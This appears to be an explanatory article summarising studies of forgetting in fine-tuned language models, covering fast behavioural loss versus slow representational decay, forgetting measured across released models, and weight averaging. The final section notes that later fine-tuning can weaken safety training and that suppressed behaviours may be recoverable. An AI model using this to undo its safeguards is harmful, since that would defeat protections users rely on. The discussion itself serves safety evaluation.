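A model may stop giving an answer but still contain the information needed to give it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of answers and the loss of underlying information separately, using an artificial language. Each sentence has 16 tokens and comes from a tree with four levels of rules. At each level, a symbol can turn into any of six interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this language, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six options.

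The transformer soon stopped producing the deleted options, whose share fell from a half to almost zero at every level. To test whether it still understood them, Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted option in a sentence with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the network's internal activations. The two versions produced almost the same activations, and the network could still use deleted options early in a sentence to predict how it would end. Both the similarity and this ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

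The loss of behaviour and the loss of representations depend differently on the learning rate. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly η. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight travels ηt in t steps, but if their directions are random, it travels only about η√t. At a learning rate of 0.0001, moving a distance of 0.01 takes 100 steps in the first case and 10,000 in the second. At a learning rate three times smaller, it takes 300 and 90,000. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold and found that the time to lose the behaviour grew as 1/η and the time to lose the representations as 1/η². The fine-tuning data therefore remove the behaviour by moving weights in a consistent direction, while the representations decay through accumulated random movement.

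Two further tests support this account. The representations decayed at the same rate when the loss stopped penalising options the model had already made very unlikely, so continued suppression was not the cause. When the training instead pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values, the model still stopped producing the deleted options, but with a strong enough pull it kept the representations for the whole run, so the change in behaviour needed only a small change in the weights.

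Fine-tuning again contradicts pretraining here, because the old task requires deleted options half the time and the new task never does. Dropping the behaviour is therefore the correct response to the new data, but the network doesn't have to lose the representations to fit those data.

After the behaviour had gone but before the representations decayed, retraining on the original language restored the options at the upper three levels much faster than training from random weights. Most of that advantage was gone once the representations had decayed. Recovery began to take longer even while the representations still seemed intact, because further fine-tuning kept making the deleted options less likely.

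Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer pretrained on English and French and fine-tuned only on English. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French, but its internal ability to tell coherent French from shuffled French declined only after about step 100. It relearned French almost at once if retrained before that point, but much more slowly if retrained later. English and Turkish, which have less in common, gave similar results. In released coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the researchers only sometimes found the same delay between losing the output and losing the internal ability.

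### How much released models forget

Most experiments on forgetting fine-tune a model on a single new task chosen by the researcher. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares almost 30 released models with the versions they started from, on 12 public tests. It counts the individual questions each model lost and gained, because average accuracy can hide losses. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, the model may now get 15 percent of the questions wrong that it used to get right, and 5 percent right that it used to get wrong.

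Some changes are due to chance, because the tests are multiple-choice. With four options and 80 percent accuracy, the model guesses about 0.2/3, or 6.7 percent, of the questions correctly. If it later gets 30 percent wrong, chance turns about 0.067 × 0.3, or 2 percent, of the questions from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract this, leaving 13 percent forgotten in the example. They assume that a model that does not know an answer guesses evenly and independently each time.

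The table shows a selection of their results, as percentages of all questions after the correction for guessing.

| Model and further training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction tuning | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on mathematics | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
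| QwQ 32B, reasoning training | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B, reasoning training | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B, reasoning training | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Ordinary instruction tuning made models forget about a tenth of their knowledge, though they often gained more than they lost. Larger models in the same family generally forgot less. Some models trained on large amounts of narrow reasoning data forgot far more, including OpenMath2, which lost over half of its earlier knowledge. INTELLECT-2 gained and lost very little, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed the model.

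A wrong answer after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that models trained on code replied to general questions with code, or gave a number where the test required a letter. Changing the prompt recovered much of the apparent loss in coding models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. The measured forgetting therefore includes both lost knowledge and a weaker tendency to follow the test's instructions, and the scores do not separate them.

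Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models would be an easy remedy for forgetting if a straight low-loss line joined them. Harmon and colleagues tried this with three 7-billion-weight models. For two of them, even a small share of the original weights made performance worse, and one averaged model often repeated the same words without answering. The third improved slightly. Prashant and colleagues found something similar in their invented-author task. A half-and-half average lost 15.7 points on the old tests for Qwen3-4B and 20.2 for Llama-3-8B, both more than ordinary fine-tuning lost. They tuned the settings for each method separately, so the fine-tuned network in the average may not be the one in the comparison. Still, where averaging made performance worse, no straight low-loss line joined the original model to its fine-tuned version.

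### What nearness means for safety training

Safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, is also fine-tuning, and later training may undo it in the same way. If a small move in weight space is enough to suppress a behaviour, a small move may also be enough to bring it back. Luo and colleagues warn that suppressing a behaviour does not ensure that the representations behind it are removed, though they did not test safety training itself. Later fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without targeting them, and the experiments on width give little reason to expect spare weights to protect them. Harmon and colleagues found that, on their questions about safety and truthfulness, the Nemotron model forgot 14 of the 50 percentage points it had known, and INTELLECT-2 forgot 1 of 67. Passing a safety test shows only how a model behaves on the tested requests at that time, so it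 is reasonable for developers to repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning, and to include in that training either safety examples or a penalty for changing the model's answers to them.
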